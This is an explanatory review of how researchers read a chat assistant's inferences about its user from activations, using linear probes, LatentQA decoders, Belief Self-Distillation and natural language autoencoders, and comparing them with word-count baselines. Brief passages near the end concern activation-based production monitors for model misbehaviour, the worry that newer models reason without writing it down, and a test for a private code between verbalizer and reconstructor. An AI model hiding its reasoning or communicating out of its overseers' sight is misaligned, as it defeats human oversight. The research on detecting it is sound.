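# Chat assistants' internal models of their users, and what happens when users' needs change

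## What does it mean for a chat assistant to model its user?

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Its answers depend on both the question and its inferences about the person asking, such as their age, their country or how much they know. Researchers call these inferences together the assistant's user model. Since about 2023, they have tried to read the user model from the network's internal activity, edit it, and find out what happens to it when the user or the user's needs change.

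Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, give a small case. A user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The assistant quotes the rate against the euro, although the user never named a currency. Two signs suggest that an inference about the person lies behind this. The behaviour is consistent, since the same assistant answers "what is the capital" with Paris. It also moves with the input: a mention of Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo would have produced answers that assume Japan. (An American packing for a week in Paris would want euros too, so the currency alone does not separate "this person is French" from "this person will be in France". It takes more questions to find out which inference is at work.)

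The user model is the set of inferences about the user that a language model holds in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Choi and colleagues set a stricter test for extracting it, requiring that the extracted features both correlate with the user's attribute and causally affect the responses. A feature that correlated with the user's nationality but had no effect on the responses would fail this test.

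Engineers also use the same phrase for whatever a product derives from its saved memories and brings into a decision, such as a written profile, as in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) recounts that older dialogue systems extracted facts about the user and stored them in an external memory, whereas current language models infer user characteristics unprompted, in their internal representations. An engineer can open a stored profile and delete a line, but the inferences inside a network have no such line to delete.

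### The 2023 conjecture

The idea in its present form goes back to an essay on interface design, *The System Model and the User Model*, in which Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued that chatbots need instruments, as cars need fuel gauges. They conjectured that for many systems the two most important internal models would be the network's models of its user and of itself. The model of itself might represent, for example, whether the network is producing fiction or nonfiction.

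Viégas and Wattenberg's best example comes from Portuguese, where a speaker usually has to choose a gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT used masculine forms with one user while helping her pick clothes for a formal event, then switched to the feminine when she mentioned that she might wear a dress. They guessed that a "gender" feature inside the network had flipped, but they did not treat the switch as proof. They wrote that any language model with a long enough context would do the same, even a giant Markov chain, which picks each next word from counts of what followed the preceding words in its training text. The user model is therefore a hypothesis about what produces the observed behaviour. They called the whole argument "tentative and untested".

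Two years later, in *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) could cite laboratory results. These included their own group's *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), which showed users a live display of the assistant's model of them.

We should expect language models to make such inferences, because training rewards them for predicting text and it helps to work out who wrote it. *Language Models Model Us* reports a test of this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. From about 300 words of a dating profile, the model identified the writer's gender correctly 86% of the time, against 50% for a baseline that knew only the proportions in the population. For sexual orientation it was right 67% of the time, well below the baseline's 93%. The ability is real but varies by trait. The test also concerned people who wrote the profiles,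 and training a model for chat may give the current user a special role that those writers lack.

### What the network computes

Chat assistants usually run on a neural network called a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, drawing on the lists for the tokens before it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that recurs in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per list, so a conversation of 650 tokens (roughly 500 words) produces about 85 million activations. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

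One such list, *h*, is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across all the numbers. Researchers often find that a property varies along a single direction, so that conversations with novices lie towards one end and conversations with experts towards the other. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) uses this regularity to score traits of the assistant itself, such as empathy and toxicity.

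A linear probe uses the regularity by computing a weighted sum of the activations, *w·h + b*, for each possible label and picking the label with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights on conversations with known labels. In steering, the researcher replaces *h* with *h* + *αv* while the model runs, where *v* is a direction and *α* is the strength of the push, and checks whether the output changes. A successful probe shows that information is available at some place in the network, but testing whether the output depends on that information requires an intervention such as steering.

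Nowhere in this machinery is there a separate record of the user. The network's weights stay fixed during a conversation, and it computes its inferences from the text it has. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, write the input to the *k*-th reply as

*H*ₖ = (*u*₁, *a*₁, …, *u*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ₋₁, *u*ₖ),

where each *u* is a user message and each *a* an assistant reply. In practice the software does not process all of this afresh for every new token. It caches intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them, which is safe because the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it.

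A correction in the sixth message cannot change what the network computed at the first, as a database would overwrite a field. The layers that process the new tokens draw on both old and new results, so a transformer has to arrive at the current answer while the superseded evidence is still available to it. A probe therefore reads the user model at a particular layer and token, and two readings from one conversation may differ. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, for example, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) read one chosen layer at the last token.

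### Truth, revealed belief, self-report and probe reading

Neplenbroek and colleagues built thousands of conversations from templates. In many of them, a simulated user states an identity and then, over six rounds, brings up foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with another group. For example, a user might say he is a man and then ask for advice about his hobby, clothing design. The researchers ran these conversations on three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B.

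This user is a man because the template defines him as one. With real people, researchers usually have to rely on a survey for this information.

A model's revealed belief about a user is the attribute its answers take for granted. "Belief" is shorthand for a pattern in the answers. If a user asks what to wear to a friend's wedding and the assistant recommends a dress, the answer assumes the user is a woman. Choi and colleagues, who introduced the term, measure revealed belief by adding follow-up questions like this to a conversation, sampling several answers, and having a second language model judge which attribute each answer assumes. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that when a user's hobbies clashed stereotypically with their stated gender, Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points depending on the pairing.

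The follow-up question can supply the attribute by itself, which weakens the measurement. Choi and colleagues noticed that Llama models almost always wrote about a woman when asked for a third-person story about the user. On real conversations, they found only two usable prompts for gender in the 8B model, and none for the 70B model or for any other attribute.

A self-report is the model's answer to a direct question about the user, such as the man asking, "What is my gender?" The three models generally did not name the stereotyped group in reply to direct questions, and some of them often declined to answer or named no group. So the same model that would suggest the man wear a dress to the wedding may tell him that he is a man, or refuse to answer, when he asks about his gender. Holmov and colleagues treat the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user as its "beliefs",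 but under the distinction used here, those answers are self-reports.

A probe reading is the label a classifier assigns from the model's activations. In clash conversations like his, Llama's probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that a probe may follow the user's wording, so a wrong reading doesn't necessarily mean the network treats him as a woman.

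Probes and direct questions can give very different results, most clearly when users don't state which group they belong to. After conversations full of stereotypically Asian items, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% without such items. When asked directly, no model mentioned the stereotyped group in more than 2% of cases for any group, so a developer who only asked the model would conclude that it had assumed nothing.

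If the revealed belief differs from the truth, the assistant has made a wrong inference and is acting on it. If the self-report differs from the revealed belief, asking the assistant is a poor way to find out what it has inferred, whether or not the inference is right. If a probe's result differs from the revealed belief, the difference is harder to interpret, because the probe may be bad or may have found information that the answers do not use.

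### Attributes, states, goals and needs

Most probing studies have looked at stable attributes such as age, gender and education, partly because labels for them are easy to get. A user model can include much more. Holmov and colleagues include interaction style and trust in AI among their 13 attributes. Viégas and Wattenberg suspected that the Bing chatbot's complaint, "You have not been a good user," came from a judgement of the user. They also used a broader concept than theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else thinks or feels, because they expected much of a user model to consist of mundane facts such as nationality.

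Passing states, such as confusion or a bad mood, may last only a few messages. A user goal is the outcome the person currently wants from the conversation, and they can change it in one sentence. A user need is what would help the person, whether or not they have said it.

Goals and needs are the hardest to check, because users leave much of the evidence out of their messages. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with assistants and privately note why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. One participant's request for help preparing for a trip looked generic, but their notes showed that they were an anxious, inexperienced international traveller going to a conference, and that they found the assistant's standard checklist irrelevant. In their next message, they asked for a structured breakdown without mentioning that complaint.

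Three leading models from spring 2026 guessed at such notes from the conversations. Another language model scored their guesses at 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, on a scale from 1 (no overlap with the person's own note) to 5. The notes contain only what people could put into words about themselves. A traveller can be wrong about what would help, so even a perfect score would not show that a model had identified the traveller's need.

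### Kinds of change

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) uses a made-up conversation in which someone wants a light laptop for travel and adds requirements along the way. A slightly extended version of this example covers the changes that matter here.

| Kind of change | What the user might write | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New detail of the same goal | "Under $900, with good Linux support." | The earlier requirements plus two more |
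| Revised detail | "I can go up to $1,200 after all." | The new budget; everything else stands |
| New task | "Now help me write to my landlord." | The letter; the laptop requirements lapse, but the person is the same |
| Proposal raised and rejected | "Would a tablet do? No, stay with laptops." | Exactly what held before |
| Different person at the keyboard | "This is his daughter. Can you check my homework?" | Her request; inferences about her father no longer apply |

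Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, give the changes of requirement a simple notation. The user's intent at time *t* is a set of goals *G*ₜ, and three operations edit it:

- Add(*g*): *G*ₜ₊₁ = *G*ₜ ∪ {*g*}
- Delete(*g*): *G*ₜ₊₁ = *G*ₜ \ {*g*}
- Replace(*g*, *g′*): *G*ₜ₊₁ = (*G*ₜ \ {*g*}) ∪ {*g′*}

The requirements currently in the set are active. A requirement is superseded when the user replaces or withdraws it, although its words remain in the conversation and the network still processes them. For example, the $900 budget is superseded once the user writes $1,200.

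A rejected proposal also adds new words to the text, but it leaves the set unchanged. Chen and colleagues isolate this case with a shopping problem in which the user asks for four bags and then suggests two. The correct total is $150 if the user accepts the idea and $300 if the user drops it. Both transcripts contain "2 bags" and differ only in the decision that follows.

A user who repeats a requirement can also seem to be changing it. *DynaRev* (2026), a test for agents that operate websites, does not count restating a requirement as overriding it. It also allows conditional changes, where the user asks for a replacement only if, say, a price exceeds some threshold. The agent then cannot know which requirement is active until it checks the condition.

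In ordinary use, most follow-up messages build on earlier ones. Of the follow-ups that Jin and colleagues collected, about 76% extended the earlier task, 17% started something new, and 4% retried or revised an earlier request. The 4% includes people who asked again after a poor answer, so it does not measure how often people changed their minds.

The set notation can't represent a change of person because it lists requirements without identifying who has them. If the user's daughter takes over the laptop search, all the requirements may stay the same, while if she asks about homework, none of them will apply. The assistant's estimate of the user's age should change in both cases. If she doesn't introduce herself, the assistant can detect the change only from her topics and her way of writing.

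### Late disclosure or a change of mind

Suppose the laptop buyer first mentions his $900 limit in his second message. He may have had it in mind from the start, settled on it after seeing the assistant's suggestions, or been ready to spend more and then changed his mind. Tannenbaum writes that such a message could come from delayed disclosure, clarification, learning from the responses, correction or a genuine change of preference, and that the transcript alone is not enough to tell these apart.

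What users mention often changes during a conversation. Tannenbaum searched 8,133 real conversations for explicit wording about nine kinds of content, including budget, location and comparison. About one follow-up message in five introduced a kind the user had not mentioned before (19.4% in a commercial collection and 21.2% in PRISM, a public one). The last message left out at least one kind mentioned earlier in 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones. The user might still want it, might have dropped it, or might think it no longer relevant. Keyword rules miss many mentions and sometimes flag wrong ones, so these figures count only visible wording and are weak evidence of how often users' goals changed.

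Researchers who script their conversations know what the simulated user wants at each turn because they decide it in advance. With natural conversations, someone has to ask the user what they want, as Jin and colleagues did.

Attributes raise the same difficulty. The woman who wrote to ChatGPT in Portuguese was already a woman before she mentioned the dress and the grammar of the replies changed. If her brother had started the conversation and handed her the keyboard just before that sentence, the transcript could have been identical. The activations would then have been identical too, because the network computes them from the text. A probe could show that the inferred gender had changed, but even a perfect probe could not show whether a different person had started typing.

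## How are inferences about the user read from activations?

A classifier learns from labeled examples, but nobody can look up what a network has inferred about a person to supply the labels. Researchers have to train on something else, and their choice determines much of what each method can find. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* had a language model play a user of a certain age and used that age as the label. Choi and colleagues used the assistant's revealed beliefs, and Holmov and colleagues used its self-reports. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used no labels. They trained one network to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description.

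### Linear probes

The dashboard group wanted to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an older Meta model whose activations are lists of 5,120 numbers. They could find no conversations labelled with these attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate them. For a male user, they told the model that the user was male and asked it to reflect this in a conversation between the user and an assistant. They ended up with 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns.

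Each label in this data is therefore the attribute that a model was told to role-play. To check that the role-play had worked, the group had GPT-4 guess the attributes from the conversations. Its guesses matched the assigned labels in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. Most of the mismatches for age were between neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. The group also tried a non-binary category but dropped it because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation and the resulting classifiers also had problems.

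For each value of an attribute, they then fitted a classifier of the form

*p*(*x*) = σ(⟨*x*, *θ*⟩), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

Here *x* is the list of activations, *θ* is a list of 5,120 weights, and ⟨*x*, *θ*⟩ is the weighted sum, which σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. Each age group has its own *θ*, which training adjusts to separate that group from all the others. Suppose a user's four sums are −2.0 for child, −0.5 for adolescent, 1.5 for adult and −3.0 for older adult. The classifiers then give 0.12, 0.38, 0.82 and 0.05, and the reading is "adult" because that score is the highest. The scores add up to more than 1 because each is calculated separately. They could also all be low, and the researchers pointed out that a user who scores low on both male and female would be read as neither.

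With 5,120 weights and only 1,920 training conversations for gender, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels, including random ones. The group therefore penalised large weights and measured accuracy on the fifth of the conversations held out of training, repeating this at every layer.

They trained two sets of probes, which differ only in where the activations come from. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence from the assistant after the last user message, "I think the age of this user is", and took the activations at its last token. The network's next job at that point is to produce an age, so anything it can work out about the user's age should be near the surface. For the control probes, they added nothing and took the activations at the end of the user's own message, where the network is about to answer whatever the user asked. (The name comes from their use in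 steering.)

| Attribute | Values | Conversations | Reading probe accuracy | Control probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 4,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | male, female | 2,400 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | some schooling, high school, college and beyond | 4,500 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | lower, middle, upper | 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Each figure comes from the layer that did best on the test conversations, which inflates it slightly. The gap between the two sets is small, about 14 of 480 conversations for gender. But the control figures are more interesting, because a reading probe measures what the model can infer after something has prompted it to infer the attribute, and real users seldom do that before asking a question.

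GPT-4 could not determine a user's education from the conversation unless the user stated it, so the group reported no agreement figure for that attribute. Yet the reading probe identified it correctly 96% of the time, most likely because it had learned how a role-played high-school graduate talks from 3,600 labelled examples, while GPT-4 had none. Accuracy generally rose with layer depth, and the group took this as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. However, *How High Is 0.6?* found that a classifier given only the wording does almost as well, so the published accuracies are not enough to show that the assistant has an internal model of the user.

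Even a probe trained on perfect labels would miss a lot. It covers only one attribute, so a researcher who wants to know whether the model represents the user as being in a hurry has to create a new set of conversations and train again. It also finds only what varies along a single direction. For example, if a network represented beginners with a high value along some direction in conversations about programming, but a low value in conversations about cooking, a probe trained on both topics might perform no better than chance even though the information is there.

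Probe accuracy also doesn't measure how important an attribute is to the network. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes this point with a speech model. Comparing the score of a probe that identifies the speaker with the score of one that identifies the sound being made means little, because the two scores share no common scale. Similarly, 0.98 for age and 0.94 for gender do not show that age was more important to Llama-2. The paper instead proposes predicting activations from known properties and measuring how much of the activations each property accounts for.

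### A decoder that answers questions

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, wanted a single tool that could read many user attributes, including some absent from its training data. Their decoder is a second language model that takes in the assistant's activations and a question in plain English, such as what nationality the assistant has inferred for the user, and writes an answer. This general method, called LatentQA, already existed, and they mainly added a way to produce training data on a large scale. The resulting dataset is called SynthSys.

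They listed 80 attributes with between 3 and 20 values each. One attribute is how often the user exercises, and one of its values is "monthly". For each value, they had language models write system prompts (instructions that an operator places before a conversation) that reveal it. One prompt for "monthly" describes the user as "someone who fits in exercise a few times each month". For each attribute, they also had the models write user questions whose best answer depends on it, such as how many calories to eat per day.

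They then ran the assistant on each pairing and kept only those where its behaviour showed the intended inference. They measured the revealed belief for each pairing from two sampled answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The judge chose from a list that included "none of the above", and it repeated the judgement with the options in up to ten different orders. Averaging these judgements gives a probability *p*(*a*) for each value *a*. A pairing with true value *a* survives if *a* has the highest probability and

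*p*(*a*) > *p*₀(*a*) + 0.01,

where *p*₀ is the same quantity with the system prompt left empty. Without this second condition, a pairing about an American user would pass merely because the model assumes the United States by default.

About 79,000 of 399,000 pairings passed the filter for Llama-3.1-8B, and about 110,000 of 422,000 for the 70B model. So even when the system prompt revealed the attribute, the smaller model's answers reflected it in only one pairing in five. Some pairings must have failed because the question didn't need the attribute after all. Still, the filter removes many cases where the stated attribute made no visible difference to the answer, which a probe would otherwise have been trained on.

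The researchers took activations from the surviving pairings only at the tokens of the user's question, not the system prompt. The question about calories doesn't mention exercise. If its activations reveal that the user exercises monthly, the network must have carried that information over from the system prompt while processing the question. That is much closer to an inference the model is using than activations at the words "a few times each month" would be.

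The decoder starts as a copy of the assistant. Its input is one question mark for each activation to be read, followed by the question in English. While the decoder runs, the software replaces its activations at the question marks with those taken from the assistant, a step called patching. In one version, the activations come from a middle layer of the assistant (layer 15 in the 8B model) and go in at the bottom of the decoder. In another, each layer's activations go into the corresponding layer of the decoder. For the training data, two stronger models rechecked each example and wrote questions and answers about it, producing nearly half a million pairs for the 8B model. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights to raise the probability of the right answer. To score an attribute after training, the researchers ask the decoder a multiple-choice question in several wordings, average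 each option's probability across the wordings, and take the option with the highest average.

A decoder for the 8B model was trained without six of the 80 attributes, namely gender, age group, religious affiliation, geographic region, employment status and marital status. It still read these six about as well as, or better than, a free-form question to the assistant did. This is some evidence that it had learned to read user attributes in general and had not just memorised the other 74. It did worse on SelfDescribe, a test in which a user describes themselves in stereotyped terms and the decoder has to name their country, occupation or religion from more than 60 possibilities.

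Inferences about the user are harder to read from real conversations. In PRISM, where users had filled in a survey about themselves, the 8B decoder matched the user's stated gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief about it 73% of the time. A decoder that reads user models should show this pattern, because it should report the model's inference even when that inference is wrong. On the 70B model, the decoder matched stated gender only 47% of the time, no better than guessing between male and female. The two models are hard to compare because they were tested on different subsets of conversations. The researchers also had no usable follow-up question to reveal the 70B model's belief, so they couldn't tell whether the decoder failed or the model's inferences were poor.

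Because the filter keeps only examples where the assistant assumed something about the user, the decoder gets little training in reporting that the assistant assumed nothing. The decoder is also a language model with its own knowledge of the world. If the activations show only that the conversation is about nappies, it can infer that the user is probably a parent, even if the assistant never did. A linear probe computes a single weighted sum, so it has much less capacity to add inferences of its own.

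Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a related problem in question-answering decoders they had trained themselves. Simple rewordings of the question shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction. When they asked one decoder about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently explained why some brand names are memorable. They had used one narrow dataset and a minimal training recipe, so Choi's decoder may well be steadier, but any decoder of this type can make up a plausible answer from the question alone.

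### Belief Self-Distillation

Role-played users and system prompts are both artificial cues, and Holmov and colleagues report that probes trained on such cues work poorly on natural conversation. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, needs no user labels. They prompt the model with questions about the user in existing conversations, then look for a compact part of the activations that is enough to reproduce its answers.

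They used about 58,000 texts. About 27,000 are real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the other 31,000 are prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get models to misbehave. They included WildJailbreak because hostile or adversarial users are rare in ordinary chat. Five of their 13 attributes are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The other eight concern how the person deals with the assistant, such as whether their intent is benign or adversarial, how much they trust AI, whether they want the truth or confirmation, and what mood they appear to be in.

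This example follows the steps for one attribute, the user's income, which can be low, middle or high. In the conversation, the user asks for the cheapest possible week in Lisbon. The conversation and all the probabilities below are invented.

The researchers first get the model's answer by asking the question in four wordings and rotating the options, because language models tend to favour certain option letters.

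| Wording | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low: 0.65 | middle: 0.30 | high: 0.05 |
| 2 | middle: 0.42 | high: 0.08 | low: 0.50 |
| 3 | high: 0.04 | low: 0.60 | middle: 0.36 |
| 4 | low: 0.65 | middle: 0.32 | high: 0.03 |

Averaging by value gives the target *b* = (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) for low, middle and high.

Next, a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, processes the conversation without any question at the end. The software takes its activations *h*ₜ at the last token of one chosen layer, 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, and multiplies them by a matrix *A*, the read map:

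*v* = *A h*ₜ.

*A* has 128 rows, so *v* is a list of 128 numbers. This is the user vector.

A second frozen copy, the student, gets the income question and never the conversation. Left alone, it could only fall back on a general guess about users, say (0.20, 0.65, 0.15). A second matrix *B*, the write map, turns the 128 numbers back into 4,096, and the software adds them to the student's activations *h*ₛ at the same layer:

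*h̃*ₛ = *h*ₛ + *B v*.

The constraint *B*ᵀ*B* = *I* keeps *B* from stretching or shrinking what it writes. The student now gives a new set of probabilities *b̂*, and training compares them with the target by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

*D*(*b* ‖ *b̂*) = Σ *b*ᵢ ln(*b*ᵢ / *b̂*ᵢ).

It is zero when the two agree. For the student's unaided guess it comes to

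0.60 ln(0.60/0.20) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.65) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.15) ≈ 0.39.

If training has brought the student to (0.55, 0.39, 0.06), the divergence is about 0.005. Training changes only *A* and *B* to lower the average divergence over all conversations and attributes. Together, *A* and *B* contain about a million numbers, compared with the model's eight billion.

The student has no other source of information about the conversation, so anything that helps it match the target must come through the 128 numbers. The teacher also computes its activations before any question is asked, so one user vector must serve for all 13 attributes. With a reading probe, by contrast, the added sentence names the attribute to be read.

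The researchers read the vector by training a linear probe for each attribute to predict the value that the model itself had rated most likely. They score the probes by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare values as much weight as common ones. Probes on the vector's 128 numbers scored 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.68 for Qwen3-8B and 0.66 for OLMo-3-7B. Probes on the full activations scored 0.70, 0.72 and 0.70, and probes on random vectors scored 0.32. Compressing the activations 32-fold lowered the scores by at most 0.04.

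Even a probe given the full activations, all 4,096 numbers, failed to predict the model's own answer about one time in five. One reason may be that the activations at one layer and one token don't hold everything the model uses when it answers. Another may be that the model forms some of its "beliefs" about users only when asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, discussing a different kind of belief, suggest that a follow-up question lets a model go back over the whole text and combine cues it had not combined before.

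The targets are also unstable. On average across attributes, only 72 to 78% of answers matched the model's majority answer for that user, so changing the wording or the order of the options often changed the result. Answers about intent were much more consistent, at 92 to 95%. None of the questions offers "cannot tell" as an option, so the model assigns a continent and an attitude to AI even to a user who wants help with a spreadsheet. Llama classified 94% of users as university-educated. The probabilities can be close to even when the model has no evidence, but a probe trained on the most probable value discards that information. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of attributes shapes the vector, which may not capture everything the model represents about a user.

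The vectors can show what the models assume about users in general, which a single probe cannot. In all three models, the vectors of different users point in nearly the same direction, with a mean cosine similarity to their average of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions). Only about a fifth of a typical vector's squared length is specific to the user. The researchers' probes classified the average vector as representing a male European with a middle income who is apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign, but they were confident only about "benign". The average probably reflects who appears in the training conversations, as the researchers note for WildChat.

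With this average subtracted, the remaining differences between users were arranged similarly in all three models, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.01 after shuffling. But all three sets of vectors come from the same conversations and the same 13 questions, so some of the similarity may come from the procedure, and the shuffled comparison does not rule that out.

### From activations to free text

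So far, a reader finds only what somebody has thought to ask about. A natural language autoencoder, the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, needs no list of attributes. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes a single list of activations *h* in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description *z*, usually four or five short paragraphs. The reconstructor gets only the description and tries to produce *h* again. Training lowers the average squared error

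*L* = E ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction suffers.

The researchers report the quality of a reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − *L*/*L*₀, where *L* is the reconstruction's error and *L*₀ is the error of always guessing the average activations. At 0.7, the reconstruction's error is 30% of *L*₀.

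Copies of the model write nonsense when they first receive activations in this form, so the researchers began with supervised training. They showed another model, Claude Opus 4.5, snippets of text that stop partway and asked it what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer and the reconstructor were both trained on these summaries, which brought the explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer more for descriptions that allowed a better reconstruction. The finished systems, for three Claude models, reached 0.6 to 0.8.

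This reward doesn't depend on whether a description is true or even readable, so the two models could in principle have developed a private code. The researchers tested for one by shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The style of the descriptions comes from Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model might be thinking, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces biases they have not studied.

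The descriptions include user traits such as gender or occupation when the context implies them. The researchers built tests with known answers and found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They add that a language model given the full text would probably score high on all of these tests, so the results do not show that the descriptions contain anything a careful reader of the conversation would miss.

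Testing of Claude Opus 4.6 produced better evidence. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to a user who had written only in English and had mentioned vodka. Descriptions of the model's activations showed that it had inferred that the user's first language was "really" Russian. References to Russian appeared before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". The researchers then counted mentions of each language in the descriptions for five such conversations, which had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

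The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. Such examples teach a model to guess what language the user "really" speaks. The reading had therefore led to a correct prediction about something outside the network. Counting the names of languages does not fully distinguish "this user is Russian" from "the reply will be in Russian", but the descriptions that the researchers quote are about the user. Researchers using probes would probably not have found this, because they would first have had to think of training one for the user's secret native language.

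A substantial share of the statements in the descriptions are false, and more training did not reduce that share. One description of a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentions. The researchers found that statements about the general theme are more often true than specific details, and that statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true than those that appear once. For a user model, this would mean giving some weight to "the user is not a native speaker" if it appears at token after token, and very little to a single remark that the user is a nurse from Leeds. But these patterns come from statements about the text, which anyone can check. They may not hold equally for statements about what the model has inferred, which nobody can check in the same way. The verbalizer could also, like a question-answering decoder, draw a conclusion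 from the activations that the model itself never drew.

The verbalizer also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each list of activations, so describing a single layer throughout the 650-token conversation from the previous section would take about 325,000 tokens. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per reading. The researchers call it impractical to cover every token of a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens, so they use the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means. This approach seems well suited to studying an assistant's inferences about its users, because researchers could find an attribute in a description that nobody had thought of, then use a probe to track it through thousands of conversations.

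In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on methods that translate a model's internal activity into text, though these methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He says the work is urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team's monitoring work is aimed at misbehaviour by the model, not at its picture of the user, so it is relevant to user models only indirectly, as an indication of how far the people who build these tools trust them.

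## Do these readings show a belief about the user or only the user's wording?

A user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" and a probe for socioeconomic status classifies the user as wealthy. The probe may be detecting the network's judgement of this person, or it may only have learned that "Rolls-Royce" occurs mostly in conversations with wealthy users. In the second case, it would also classify a mechanic who mentions a customer's Rolls-Royce as wealthy. Viégas and Wattenberg asked whether such a probe had found "a world model or a word model" in a 2024 talk about their group's probes, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*.

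Their control sentence, "George told me his friend has a Rolls Royce", mentions the same car but a different owner, so it is hardly evidence about the user's income. They put a series of brands into both sentences, ordered by average market price from Kia up to Rolls-Royce, and compared the probe's predictions. They also tried "My dad has a", which is a less clear-cut control because someone whose father has a Rolls-Royce is more likely to be well off.

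The series is a better test than a single pair of sentences. A classifier that only adds up a score for each word or pair of words gives a sentence the total

*S* = *S*(owner phrase) + *S*(brand),

so changing Kia to Rolls-Royce raises the total by the same amount whoever owns the car. It cannot produce a steep rise for the user's own car and a flat line for the car of George's friend. A linear probe also only adds, so if its readings do show that difference, the network must have combined the brand with the owner before the probe read anything. Viégas and Wattenberg concluded that their probe had passed and was reading a user model, not simple word associations.

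That is good evidence for sentences of this kind. But these sentences state outright who owns what, and they cover only one attribute. The evidence doesn't show how much of a probe's accuracy on whole conversations comes from combining clues about the user and how much comes from the vocabulary.

### How far the words alone go

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg measured the second part for the dashboard group's probes. He reduced each of the group's role-played conversations to counts of its words, pairs of adjacent words, and strings of two to four characters. A standard weighting (TF-IDF) made items that occur in nearly every conversation count for little. He trained several classifiers on four-fifths of the conversations, using part of that data to choose the best, which was always a linear one, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

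This text-only baseline doesn't use a language model, so its classifier can learn that a Rolls-Royce is expensive only from the labels in its training data.

| Attribute | Chance | Text-only baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
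| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe's score falls within the interval for the word-count baseline. The control probes, which read the activations just before the assistant answers, all score slightly below the baseline. The language model's activations therefore predicted these users' ages no better than word counts did.

Garg also expresses each score as a share of the room that the baseline leaves:

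*U* = (probe − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

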